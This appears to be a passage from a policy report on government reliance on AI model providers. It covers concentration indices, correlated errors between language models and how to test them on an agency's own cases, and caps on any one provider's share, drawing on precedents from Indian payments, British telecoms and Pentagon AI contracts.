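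Microsoft said the impact was broad because many organisations that run critical services use CrowdStrike. Government policy had contributed to this reliance. In 2021 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, chose CrowdStrike to help protect the networks of federal civilian agencies, according to FedScoop's *Federal government agencies affected by worldwide IT outage*.

CrowdStrike's update was ordinary software on customers' own machines, many of which staff had to repair by hand. A provider can restore a hosted AI model centrally, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day, so the length of the CrowdStrike disruption is a poor guide to how long an AI failure would last. The lesson about counting still applies, because a provider's share of all systems can understate its share of critical ones. Suppose a provider's models are behind 180 of the 3,611 entries in the federal inventory, or 5%. If 150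 of those entries are among the 445 high-impact systems, the provider's share of that group is 34%. Counting users or contract value can mislead in the same way, because a drafting tool may have a hundred times as many users as a dispatch system.

### Twenty critical systems

For example, a government might identify 20 critical systems. If, according to its contracts, provider A supplies the model for 14 of them and providers B, C and D supply two each, the providers' shares would be 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%.

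Economists often summarise such shares with a concentration index, also called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared shares:

0.70² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52

The index would be 1 if one provider supplied everything and 0.25 if four providers had equal shares. It is also the chance that two systems picked at random use the same provider, which is 52% for these twenty systems if the first pick is put back before the second.

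The officials then question the contractors and learn that B has no model of its own and that its two systems send their text to A's model. A's true share is therefore 16 out of 20, or 80%, and the index becomes 0.80² + 0.10² + 0.10² = 0.66. B no longer counts as a model provider, but it should stay on the map as a contractor, because its two systems would still stop if B went bankrupt.

The officials then ask how many people each system serves. Each of the 16 systems on A's model serves half a million people, for a total of 8 million. C's two systems serve 10 million because one of them pays the national pension. D's systems serve 2 million.

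| How the officials count | A | B | C | D | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems, according to contracts | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.52 |
| Systems, by the model they actually use | 80% | – | 10% | 10% | 0.66 |
| People served, by the model they actually use | 40% | – | 50% | 10% | 0.42 |

When dependencies are weighted by people served, C is the largest and the government looks less concentrated than it did at the start. Both counts are correct, but they measure different effects of a failure. A failure at A would put 16 offices into emergency mode on the same day, which would strain the staff who coordinate the response. A failure at C would affect more of the public through only two offices. The effect of any limit on provider share therefore depends on which count it uses.

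Weighting by people counts someone three times if they use three systems, and it gives a late pension payment the same weight as a late ambulance. An agency could weight by expected harm instead, but the weights would depend on judgements that are easy to manipulate, for instance to understate a favoured provider's share. It seems best to publish the unweighted count alongside any weighted one, and to fix the weights before calculating the shares.

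The officials should repeat the count for each layer. For example, nine of the 16 systems on A's model might run in one cloud company's data centres and the other seven in a second company's. If the four systems on C's and D's models also run in the first cloud, an outage there would stop 13 of the 20 systems, including all four that don't use A. The index for models would not show this.

### Signs of a poor map

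Agencies' records often lack the model version. The provider's name is enough to identify which agencies a company-wide outage would affect, but a faulty update may affect only one version. An agency that had recorded only "Claude" couldn't have told from its records whether the June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 affected it. The map should separately mark systems listed as "latest version", because the provider can change the model without the agency doing anything.

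It is also a bad sign if contractors haven't disclosed the models they use. Leaving their systems out of the calculation gives a falsely precise answer. If officials can identify the model behind only 16 of the 20 systems, and A's model runs 12 of those, A's share of the known systems is 75%. Its share of all 20 could be anywhere from 60% to 80%, and the map should show that range. If a long list of direct suppliers includes no subcontractors, it is more likely that nobody asked about them than that none exist.

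Finally, every entry needs the date somebody last checked it. Agencies had to submit their 2025 inventories by 22 December, and ten weeks later the State Department replaced the model in StateChat over a weekend. A yearly inventory can't keep up with changes like that. The map will stay current only if whoever changes a system's model has to update the entry before the new model goes live.

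## Testing whether different models make the same mistakes

A benefits office might decide claims with one company's model and check every decision with a second company's. The second model will catch most of the first one's mistakes if the two err independently, but if both misread the same rule, the second will approve the first one's wrong decision and the claimant will lose money. prue's proposal to compare several models' outputs on important decisions works only if their errors are reasonably independent.

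### Independently written software

Software engineers faced this question decades ago with N-version programming. Separate teams write the same program from one specification, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. The method's promised reliability depends on the versions failing independently.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program. Six versions never failed, and the worst failed on just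 under 1% of inputs.

Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the failures had been independent, there would have been about 127 such inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight versions failed together on two of the inputs. Copying is an unlikely explanation, because the shared faults in the first analysis all involved students from both universities. Several mistakes involved geometry. For example, more than one programmer remembered that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is zero, but forgot that they also do at 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought the specification was sound, and suggested that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to make the same mistake.

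Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of the method, and his former students objected that the programmers in the experiment, who were students, had worked casually, tested too little and been given too small a problem. They said identical faults were rare in their own experiments. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had counted faults in the program text and never tested whether failures coincided. Programs with quite different faults can fail on the same input. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics then ran the same analysis on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently. This largely settles the question of independence, but all these programs were small and written by students, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other software.

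Voting still helped a great deal. According to the reply, a single version failed on average on 700 inputs in a million, and three versions voting together failed on 40. If the versions had failed independently, the three together would have failed on about one input in a million, based on the failure counts that Knight and Leveson published.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of students. Using models from several companies and three programming languages, they obtained 48 programs that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, whereas 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Taking a majority vote among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The most common mistake was again geometric. Many programs computed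 the circle through three points when they needed the smallest circle containing them. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, because voting can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs make. None of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex agent failed, so anyone who had known in advance to choose one of them would have done better than by voting.

### How often models choose the same wrong answer

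*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors in language models. It uses three datasets. The first, from the AI platform Hugging Face, contains 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. The second, from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, contains 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. For the third, the researchers had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job description.

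For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers calculated the error agreement rate, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Helm's questions have three wrong options each, so models that picked among them at random would agree a third of the time. Most of the Hugging Face questions have nine wrong options, which makes chance agreement much lower. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much various features of a pair of models raise the rate.

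| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.127 | 0.333 |
| Average error agreement rate | 0.423 | 0.600 |
| Increase if both models come from one company | 0.066 | 0.022 |
| Increase if both have the same base architecture | 0.076 | No data |
| Increase if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 0.050 | 0.135 |

On Helm, accuracy has about six times as much effect as a shared company on how often two models agree when both are wrong. An agency that buys the two best models from rival companies may therefore get a pair that is especially likely to make the same mistakes. The résumé ratings have no right answer, so the researchers rated 450 pairings themselves and compared the models' ratings with their own. Models departed from the human ratings in similar directions, with a correlation of about 0.65 for a typical pair from different companies.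 Higher accuracy again raised the correlation, but the effect of a shared company was too small to distinguish from chance.

A Google model, text-unicorn, and a model from the company Writer, palmyra-x-v3, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that different vendor labels are weak evidence of independence, since companies sometimes build on common base models and test against the same benchmarks.

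But the comparison with chance probably exaggerates the problem, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two students who have never met will often choose the same one. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares each pair's shared mistakes with how often other models choose the same wrong answer to that question. A fair baseline for Helm would be higher than a third, though it is hard to say by how much.

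Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen model. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected from 20 unrelated random rankings. Some of that gap is legitimate, because weak applicants should rank low everywhere. But several offices could also wrongly turn away the same family, and applying again elsewhere would then help the family less than it expects.

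### The chance that both models are wrong

The error agreement rate covers only cases in which both models fail. Two highly accurate models might give the same wrong answer in nine out of ten of those cases, yet both fail only once in 10,000 cases overall. To judge a cross-check, an agency also needs to know how often both models fail.

This depends on each model's error rate, p₁ and p₂, and on the correlation between their errors, ρ. The correlation is 0 if errors by one model are no guide to errors by the other, and 1 if both err on exactly the same cases. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the standard formula:

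chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If each model is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of cases. If the correlation is 0.5, the second term adds 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 4.5%, for a total of 5.5%. For 10,000 decisions, that means:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 8,100 | 8,550 |
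| Exactly one wrong | 1,800 | 900 |
| Both wrong | 100 | 550 |
| Share of the first model's errors that the second gets right | 90% | 45% |

If the decision is to grant or refuse, there is only one wrong answer, so the error agreement rate is always 100% and all 550 errors pass the cross-check. If the models choose among several answers, their errors can differ. At Helm's average rate of 60%, about 330 of the 550 errors would match and pass unnoticed, while the other 220 would show up as disagreements.

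The formula also shows why an agency shouldn't avoid accurate models just because they tend to agree. Two models that are each wrong 3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.7, are both wrong in about 2.1% of cases. That is much lower than 5.5%, even though their errors are more correlated.

### Forecasts and newer models

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, May 2026) compared three models on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on each question was the model's stated probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini.

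The models may have learned some outcomes during training. Spiro flagged 27.1% of the questions as probable leaks because all three models answered them correctly with extreme confidence. Removing those questions changed the average correlation from 0.77 to 0.78, so this obvious kind of leakage doesn't explain the result.

The way Spiro measures error is a bigger problem. Every forecaster's error depends on the same outcome, so a surprising event pushes all the errors in the same direction. Three forecasters who put every question at about 40% would have errors with a correlation close to 1, even if all they had in common was not knowing the future. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared flaw.

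Both studies used models that are now old. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 newer models from nine providers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average correlation between errors was 0.46 on a mix of standard tests and 0.38 on a harder test. Using different providers lowered it only slightly, from 0.53 to 0.46 on the mix and from 0.40 to 0.38 on the harder test. If two models were each wrong 10% of the time, correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 would make both wrong in 4.4% to 5.1% of cases. The correlation of 0.5 used in the example is therefore only a little pessimistic.

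Chen then gave competition mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 problems may also have wrong official answers, which would make correct models appear to fail. But the rate estimated from correlations between pairs of models was only 2.3%. Chen proved that groups of three or more models can have the same error rates and pairwise correlations and still differ in how often they all fail. An agency that wants to use three models therefore has to count how often all three are wrong together, rather than estimate it from results for pairs.

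Adding models also brings less new information than adding the same number of independent evaluators would. According to *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models that classified software were equivalent to about 1.6 independent evaluations. Gorbett and colleagues cite work by Kohli in which a panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to about two votes. A common formula for the effective number of votes is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of models and ρ is the correlation between them. For five models with a correlation of 0.5, it gives 1.7.

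Using models from different companies does not reliably prevent shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 models from five families judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second way of reading the verdicts, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair can matter a great deal, even though the company name is a poor basis for choosing.

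The evidence on coding is a little more favourable to using different models. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the success rate from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain possible if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from the same model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain, so asking one model five times is a poor substitute for asking different ones. Failures overlapped more on unusual inputs, where agencies most want a second opinion.

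Nogueira and colleagues also found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, while Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more. Both results can be true, because Nogueira's team recorded whether programs failed the same tests, and Kim's recorded which wrong answer two models chose when both failed. The studies also used different tasks and models. It is probably unwise to assume that the next generation of models will be either more or less alike.

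### How the choice of baseline changes the result

The strongest challenge to this research is *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), written partly by a co-author of Kim's study and a co-author of the original theorem on algorithmic monoculture. It reanalysed the Helm and Hugging Face answers with a baseline that allows some questions to be harder than others. With this baseline, the correlations shrank substantially, and some changed from strongly positive to slightly negative.

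Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 claims are hard and the rest are easy. Two models make no errors on the easy claims, and each is wrong on half of the hard ones, independently of the other. Each model then makes 1,000 errors, or 10% overall, and both are wrong on 500 claims, a quarter of the hard ones. An analyst who did not separate hard from easy claims would expect independent models to share only 100 errors, and would calculate a correlation of 0.44 from the 500 they do share. Among the hard claims alone, the errors are uncorrelated.

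Adjusting for question difficulty can hide correlated errors, because analysts usually have to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation nearly vanished, because questions that all of those models got wrong counted as hard. It reappeared when they added other companies' models, some of which could answer those questions. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any correlation. They recommend choosing the models, questions and baseline for stated reasons and checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable choices. By that standard, they found some real monoculture on Hugging Face, where models clustered by developer and family, but could not settle the question for Helm.

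The objection matters less to an agency that only wants to know whether a cross-check works. In the example, 500 wrong decisions get through whichever baseline is right. Knight and Leveson took the same view of programs that fail on the same input, writing that from an operational standpoint "it merely matters that they do". But the remedy depends on the cause. If a case is hard for every model, buying another one will help little, and the agency needs better evidence or an experienced caseworker. If two models share a flaw because of how their companies trained them, a model trained differently might catch the resulting errors.

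### What more training can correct

In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) mathematically separate two sources of shared error. Some errors come from chance in training, such as a random starting point. If a developer trains several models on the same data with fresh randomness, the models may err on different cases. Under certain conditions, the chance that all of them fail on a given case falls exponentially with the number of models.

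Other errors come from the data. If a training set contains no one from a rare group of qualified applicants, nothing in it distinguishes them from unqualified ones, and every model trained on it may reject them. Retraining on the same data won't fix this. If the group makes up one in 1,000 applicants, a random sample of 1,000 past cases has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 5,000 has a 0.7% chance.

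The distinction is useful even though the theorems concern simple yes-or-no classifiers and an agency can't retrain a commercial language model from scratch. If a legislature changed a residence rule last month, the new text is probably missing from every provider's training data. Switching providers won't supply it, but the agency can give the current rule to whichever model it uses.

### A test on an agency's own cases

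Published correlations come from exam questions, coding problems and forecasts, so they are only a rough guide to benefit claims or customs declarations. An agency can measure its own in five steps:

1. Collect several hundred closed cases, some at random and some chosen because they are unusual. Have two experienced caseworkers settle the right answer without seeing any model's output. Appeals alone would give a distorted sample, and published cases may be in the models' training data.
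2. Run each model in the exact version, and with the same instructions and documents, that the live system would use. Keep the form of the answer the same too. Chen found that models failed together more often on science questions when they had to write an answer instead of choosing one from a list.
3. Count each model's errors and the cases that both got wrong, separately for routine and unusual cases. If there is more than one possible wrong answer, also count how often the two gave the same one.
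4. Compare the shared errors with the number that independence would produce. As Nogueira and colleagues calculate it, this is the first model's errors times the second's, divided by the number of cases.
5. Read every shared error and write down its cause.

Suppose an office does this for 500 claims that it can only grant or refuse.

| | Routine | Unusual | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims tested | 400 | 100 | 500 |
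| Model A wrong | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Model B wrong | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Both wrong, if independent | 0.4 | 18 | 6 |
| Both wrong, as counted | 2 | 28 | 30 |

Over all 500 claims, the models share five times as many errors as expected if their errors were independent. Calculating the expected number of shared errors separately for each of the two groups gives a total of 18.4, so the difference in difficulty between the groups explains about half of the excess. The rest suggests that the models also have something else in common, or that the unusual claims vary in difficulty.

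The office must also correct for the high share of unusual claims in its test. If these make up only 5% of its live work, the two models will both be wrong on about 1.9% of live claims, rather than the uncorrected 6%. Model A alone would be wrong on about 4.4%, so model B would also be wrong on 43% of the claims that A gets wrong.

These estimates are rough. Routine claims are most of the work, and two shared errors in 400 of them are compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 1.8%. Even if an office finds no shared errors in 400 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75%, or 7,500 claims in a million. The office should use a larger routine sample if an error could cause serious harm, and repeat the test when either provider changes its model.

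Once the system is running, nobody knows the right answers in advance, but a check from Gorbett and colleagues can reveal some shared errors. The office asks each model separately whether a claimant meets the residence rule and whether the claimant fails to meet it. A model that accepts both statements must be wrong about one of them, and if both models accept both statements, they share an error. In the researchers' tests of text answers, the check exposed 30% to 78% of the false claims that both models accepted, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes. It can't detect a model that misreads the rule consistently, so finding no contradictions is only weak evidence that the models don't share errors.

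### When a rule or a person adds more than another model

The list of shared errors is the best guide to what the office should add next. If 14 of the 30 come from miscounting months of residence, a few lines of code can do the count correctly, provided the dates in the file are reliable. A third model might get some of the 30 right, but the wrong answer shared by the first two would still win a majority vote. Adding the third model would help only if the office required all three to agree and sent cases where they disagreed to a person.

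Rule-based checks work best for dates, sums, income limits and missing documents, where staff can write down exactly what must be true. These checks aren't trained on the text the models learned from, so they are unlikely to share the models' blind spots. But if the policy team misunderstands the law and puts its reading into both the models' instructions and the code, the models and the checks will give the same wrong answer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* describes the same weakness in groups of models, which all judge work against a specification they did not write.

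A human reviewer adds most when the evidence is ambiguous, the rule is new or the answer depends on information outside the file. In the example, unusual claims make up 5% of the live work but contain about three-quarters of the errors that both models make. If caseworkers decided all the unusual claims themselves and model B checked the rest, the share of wrong decisions that nobody caught would fall from 1.9% to about 0.5%. This assumes that staff can recognise unusual claims in advance and always decide them correctly, which is optimistic. People also make the same mistakes as each other, as Knight and Leveson's students did. Reviewers should also reach their own answer before they see the models', or they may adopt the models' answer.

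Many offices would be inclined to send people only the cases on which the models disagree, which saves time but means that nobody checks for errors the models share. The Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) advises treating unanimous agreement on ambiguous or novel cases as a possible warning sign. An office can act on this by also reviewing a random sample of the cases on which the models agree. At the error rate in the example, a sample of 1,000 would contain about 19 mistakes, enough to show a pattern.

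The office also has to decide what happens to a case while the models disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system around Gothenburg that ran two different programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. A benefits office can hold a new claim for a day while someone checks it, but holding a pension payment that is due tomorrow may do more harm than paying a slightly wrong amount. An ambulance service cannot safely wait, so a second model is useful only if a dispatcher can settle the disagreement within seconds.

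## Setting a limit on any one provider's share

If one provider supplies most of a government's critical systems, and tests show that rivals can do the work well enough, the government can cap that provider's share. A cap is binding, unlike a diversity target, which is a stated goal of spreading systems across providers with no penalty for missing it. As of early December 2026, no government is known to have set a numerical cap on any one provider's share of its own AI systems, so the closest precedents come from payments, telecoms and raw materials.

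### Choices in the design of a cap

Officials writing a cap first have to decide what to count. In the earlier example of twenty systems, provider A's model runs 16 of them once contractors have disclosed what they use, but those 16 serve only 40% of the people. A 50% cap on the share of systems would force six of them to switch providers, while a 50% cap on the share of people served would not force any to switch. A simple count of critical systems is probably the best place to start, because agencies can check it and it is hard to manipulate.

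The cap should apply to a provider's models, regardless of who sells them. If it applied to contracts, an agency could comply while still relying on the same provider by buying its models through a reseller. Clouds and large contractors need their own limits, because several models can depend on the same cloud or contractor.

The number of usable providers limits how low the cap can be. Four providers can't all stay below 25%, and a cap just above that would prevent the other three from taking over all the work if one withdrew. With a 30% cap, each provider can run at most six of the twenty systems. If one of the four leaves, the other three can run only 18, and no provider can take the remaining two without breaking the cap. A 35% cap allows seven each, so three providers can cover all twenty. Officials should therefore set the cap high enough for the remaining providers to cover every system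 after one leaves, or allow it to be suspended temporarily in an emergency.

A cap also works better across a whole government than inside each agency. To meet a 35% limit on its own, an office with three systems would need a different provider for each, which means extra testing. Under a government-wide cap, it can use one provider for all three while other offices use others. But someone must then decide which agency has to give up the popular model, since none will volunteer.

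The time allowed can range from months to years. The Pentagon, under heavy pressure, needed more than six months to move most of its classified work off Claude. A gentler method is to leave existing systems alone but approve no new ones that use the leader's model. If A runs 14 of 20 critical systems and gets no more, its share falls below 30% only when the government has 47 critical systems. That could happen quickly if critical uses grow as fast as the US inventory, which roughly doubled in a year. If they don't, the cap will have little effect for a long time.

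Some systems will need exemptions because only one model can do the work safely. Each exemption should have an end date and a named official responsible for it, and the central office should publish each provider's share both with and without exempt systems. Otherwise a government could nominally meet its cap by exempting the most important systems.

### What a cap does to the risk

Suppose each provider is out of action on 1% of days, independently of the others. On average, 1% of the government's systems are then down however it divides them among providers, so a cap doesn't change the average. For twenty systems, that is 73 lost system-days a year (20 × 365 × 0.01).

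It does change how the losses are bunched together. Variance measures how far a quantity swings around its average. A provider with share s, which fails with probability p, contributes s² × p(1 − p) to the variance of the share of systems down. Adding up the contributions gives:

variance = p(1 − p) × concentration index

In the example, the original contracts give four providers 14, 2, 2 and 2 systems, so the index is 0.52. Redistributing the systems to 6, 6, 4 and 4 satisfies a 30% cap and cuts the index to 0.26, which halves the variance.

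| | One provider for all 20 | 14, 2, 2, 2 | 6, 6, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration index | 1 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| System-days lost per year | 73 | 73 | 73 |
| Standard deviation of the number of systems down | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Days per year with at least one provider down | 3.7 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Days per year with at least half the systems down | 3.7 | 3.7 | 0.2 |

The last row is the main argument for a cap. With the original split, A's failure alone stops 14 systems, which happens on about four days a year. With the new split, half the systems stop only if at least two providers fail on the same day, which happens about once in five and a half years. The 14, 2, 2, 2 split does no better on this measure than a single provider, despite having four suppliers.

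Whether this is worth paying for depends on how harm grows with the number of systems down. Harm probably grows faster than the number of systems, because the offices compete for the same emergency staff and can't take over each other's work. If it grows with the square of that number, the new split cuts the expected harm by about half. If 14 systems failing together do exactly 14 times as much harm as one, spreading the failures out only makes a government's losses more predictable.

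### Where the benefit shrinks

These results assume that the providers fail independently. If their failures have a correlation of ρ, the formula becomes:

variance = p(1 − p) × (index + ρ × (1 − index))

With a correlation of 0.5, the new split reduces the variance by only 17%, and with a correlation of 1 it doesn't reduce it. A cloud outage, a shortage of computing capacity or a flaw in a common chip can raise the correlation. Even a rare common cause can matter more than everything else in the table. If one shared cloud fails on 0.2% of days and takes down all four models, all twenty systems fail together on 0.7 days a year. That is several times as often as independent failures would take down half of them under the new split. A cap on models also does little to prevent the shared wrong answers described in the previous section, since models from different companies often misread the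 same cases.

Spreading the work across more providers makes small failures more frequent. With four providers, at least one is down on about 14 days a year, compared with about four days with a single provider. Each incident affects fewer offices, but the central team has to respond more often. Leaks of sensitive data also become more likely, and a single leak can do lasting damage however many agencies are unaffected.

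A cap can also force agencies to use a worse provider. Suppose A is down on 1% of days and each of the other three on 3%. Changing the split of systems from 14, 2, 2, 2 to 6, 6, 4, 4 then raises the total loss from 117 system-days a year to 175, but reduces the days with at least half the systems down from 3.7 a year to about 1.0. That could be worthwhile for dispatch systems but not for a service whose users can wait a day.

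Differences in accuracy may matter more than differences in reliability, because they affect agencies' decisions every day. If an agency decides 100,000 claims a year and has to move from a model that errs on 3% of them to one that errs on 5%, it makes 2,000 more wrong decisions every year, whether or not any provider fails. Before a central office orders such a move, it should have both models' results on the agency's own cases.

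### India's cap on payment apps

The most informative precedent is India's attempt to limit any one app's share of transactions on the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which Indians use to send money instantly between bank accounts. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, announced the cap in November 2020. No third-party app may initiate more than 30% of all UPI transactions, counted over the preceding three months. Apps already above the limit had until the end of 2022 to comply.

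They did not meet it, and NPCI's *Guidelines on volume cap for Third Party App Providers (TPAPs) in UPI* (2022) gave them two more years, citing UPI's current use and future potential. It also urged other banks and companies to expand. In December 2024 NPCI moved the deadline again, to 31 December 2026. Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline* (2026) reports that a third postponement is likely, though NPCI had not decided as of 30 November. The newspaper's source expected a shorter extension this time and did not rule out a higher cap.

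PhonePe and Google Pay, the two largest apps, are both still above the limit, though Google Pay is now less than two percentage points over it. The figures come from Business Standard and Outlook Business.

| | PhonePe | Google Pay | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | – | 80% |
| May 2024 | – | – | 86% |
| October 2024 | 47.7% | 37.4% | 85.1% |
| May 2026 | – | – | 79% |
| October 2026 | 45.1% | 31.9% | 77% |

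For more than three years after the announcement, the market became more concentrated. The leaders' share has fallen since 2024, and their combined contribution to the concentration index has dropped from 0.37 to 0.31. The cap probably explains little of this decline. Two new apps, Navi and super.money, won 5.5% of the market within two years. NPCI also approved 20 new app providers in 2024, promoted its own app, and relaxed the rules on features to help small competitors. The threat of the cap may have encouraged some of these entrants, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the other changes.

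NPCI's enforcement is mild, since an app that reaches the limit has to stop signing up new users but can keep its existing ones. If PhonePe's volume stayed constant, total UPI volume would have to grow by half before PhonePe's share fell to 30%, and its existing users may well make more payments in the meantime. NPCI has still hesitated to enforce the limit, partly because smaller apps were expected to fund their growth with income from a merchant fee that the government has not brought back.

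PhonePe's executives reject the reason for the cap. Sameer Nigam, the chief executive, told a conference held by the newspaper that the company's size doesn't keep competitors out, because 600 million Indians have yet to join UPI. Rahul Chari, the chief technology officer, called systemic risk "a solved engineering problem", because every app connects to the same network and customers can switch if one fails. Both have an obvious interest in opposing the cap. Chari's argument is still serious for payments, but if PhonePe failed, almost half the country's transactions would move to the other apps at once, and they might not cope.

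The UPI example carries over poorly to government AI, because an agency can't replace the model inside a claims system as easily as a shopper opens a second app. That makes concentration more dangerous for agencies than for UPI users, and it also makes a cap more expensive to meet. On the other hand, a government capping its own suppliers only has to instruct its agencies, rather than change the habits of 450 million people. The Indian experience suggests that it should do this before one provider is far above the limit, since officials have more reason to postpone the cap with each year they wait.

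### Limits on telecoms vendors and countries

Britain adopted a cap in January 2020 and abandoned it within six months. The government barred "high-risk vendors", in practice mainly the Chinese company Huawei, from the core of new mobile and fibre networks and limited them to 35% of the outer part, which connects to customers. The National Cyber Security Centre recommended 35% to balance the risk of Huawei's equipment against the risk of having too few suppliers. Operators had three years to comply, and BT estimated that complying would cost it about £500 million over five years.

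In May 2020 the United States restricted Huawei's access to chips made with American technology. British officials concluded that they could no longer vouch for Huawei's future equipment. In July the government banned new purchases of the company's 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove what they had by the end of 2027. As a result, the 35% limit was never tested as a permanent rule.

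The limit also applied only to suppliers the government distrusted. An operator could have bought everything else from Ericsson, so a failure at Ericsson would have been as damaging as before. Removing Huawei left Britain's large mobile operators with two main suppliers, Ericsson and Nokia. If three suppliers with equal shares become two, the concentration index rises from 0.33 to 0.50. Governments that ban an AI provider for security reasons face the same problem, because its work has to go to the remaining providers.

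Under the EU's Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024, the EU should by 2030 get no more than 65% of its yearly consumption of each strategic raw material from any single country outside the EU, at any relevant stage of processing. When the Commission proposed the law in 2023, China supplied 97% of the EU's magnesium. The limit is a benchmark, so a company that buys all its magnesium from China breaks no rule. It is too early to judge the result.

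Counting by country is still relevant to AI. A European ministry that divides its systems between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic has three providers, but all three must obey the US government. An export order like the one that shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 could cover several companies at once. A ministry worried about such an order would have to cap the share of its systems that depends on any one country's providers, as well as the share that depends on any one company.

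### The Pentagon's eight agreements

On 1 May 2026 the Defense Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* reports that it was unclear whether all eight already had permission to operate there. Emil Michael, the research and engineering chief, explained that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Soon afterwards he told a conference that the department would never again be "single-threaded" with one model, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says*.

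The eight agreements do not give the department eight independent models, because Oracle takes part as a cloud company and Michael described Microsoft and Amazon as infrastructure companies. Rand Waldron, an Oracle executive, told the outlet that officials want to replace Anthropic with four model providers. Including open models, which the department can run without relying on the developer's servers, may be more valuable than the number of agreements. Several companies could host such a model, so it could serve as a true second source.

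Neither report mentions a limit on any supplier's share, and the department can hold eight agreements while doing nearly all its work on one company's model. Toh and Mullins point to media reports that the military is relying more broadly on OpenAI, a possible sign that it now favours that company. Without figures for each provider's share of the workload, outsiders can't tell whether the Pentagon has spread its dependence across several providers or shifted it from one to another.

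Adding suppliers has also been slow. Michael said that putting a model on a classified system takes a lot of work, so he could not just turn on a few others when the dispute with Anthropic began. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that even for unclassified work, OpenAI's product joined the approved list only after months of security testing. This delay is a drawback of using several suppliers, but it is also a reason to add them early, because an agency that has lost its provider can't wait months for security testing.

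Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that the agreements were "long overdue". She also said that users who can compare several models' answers learn that the models differ and where each goes wrong, which may make them less likely to trust any one model too much.

### The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act

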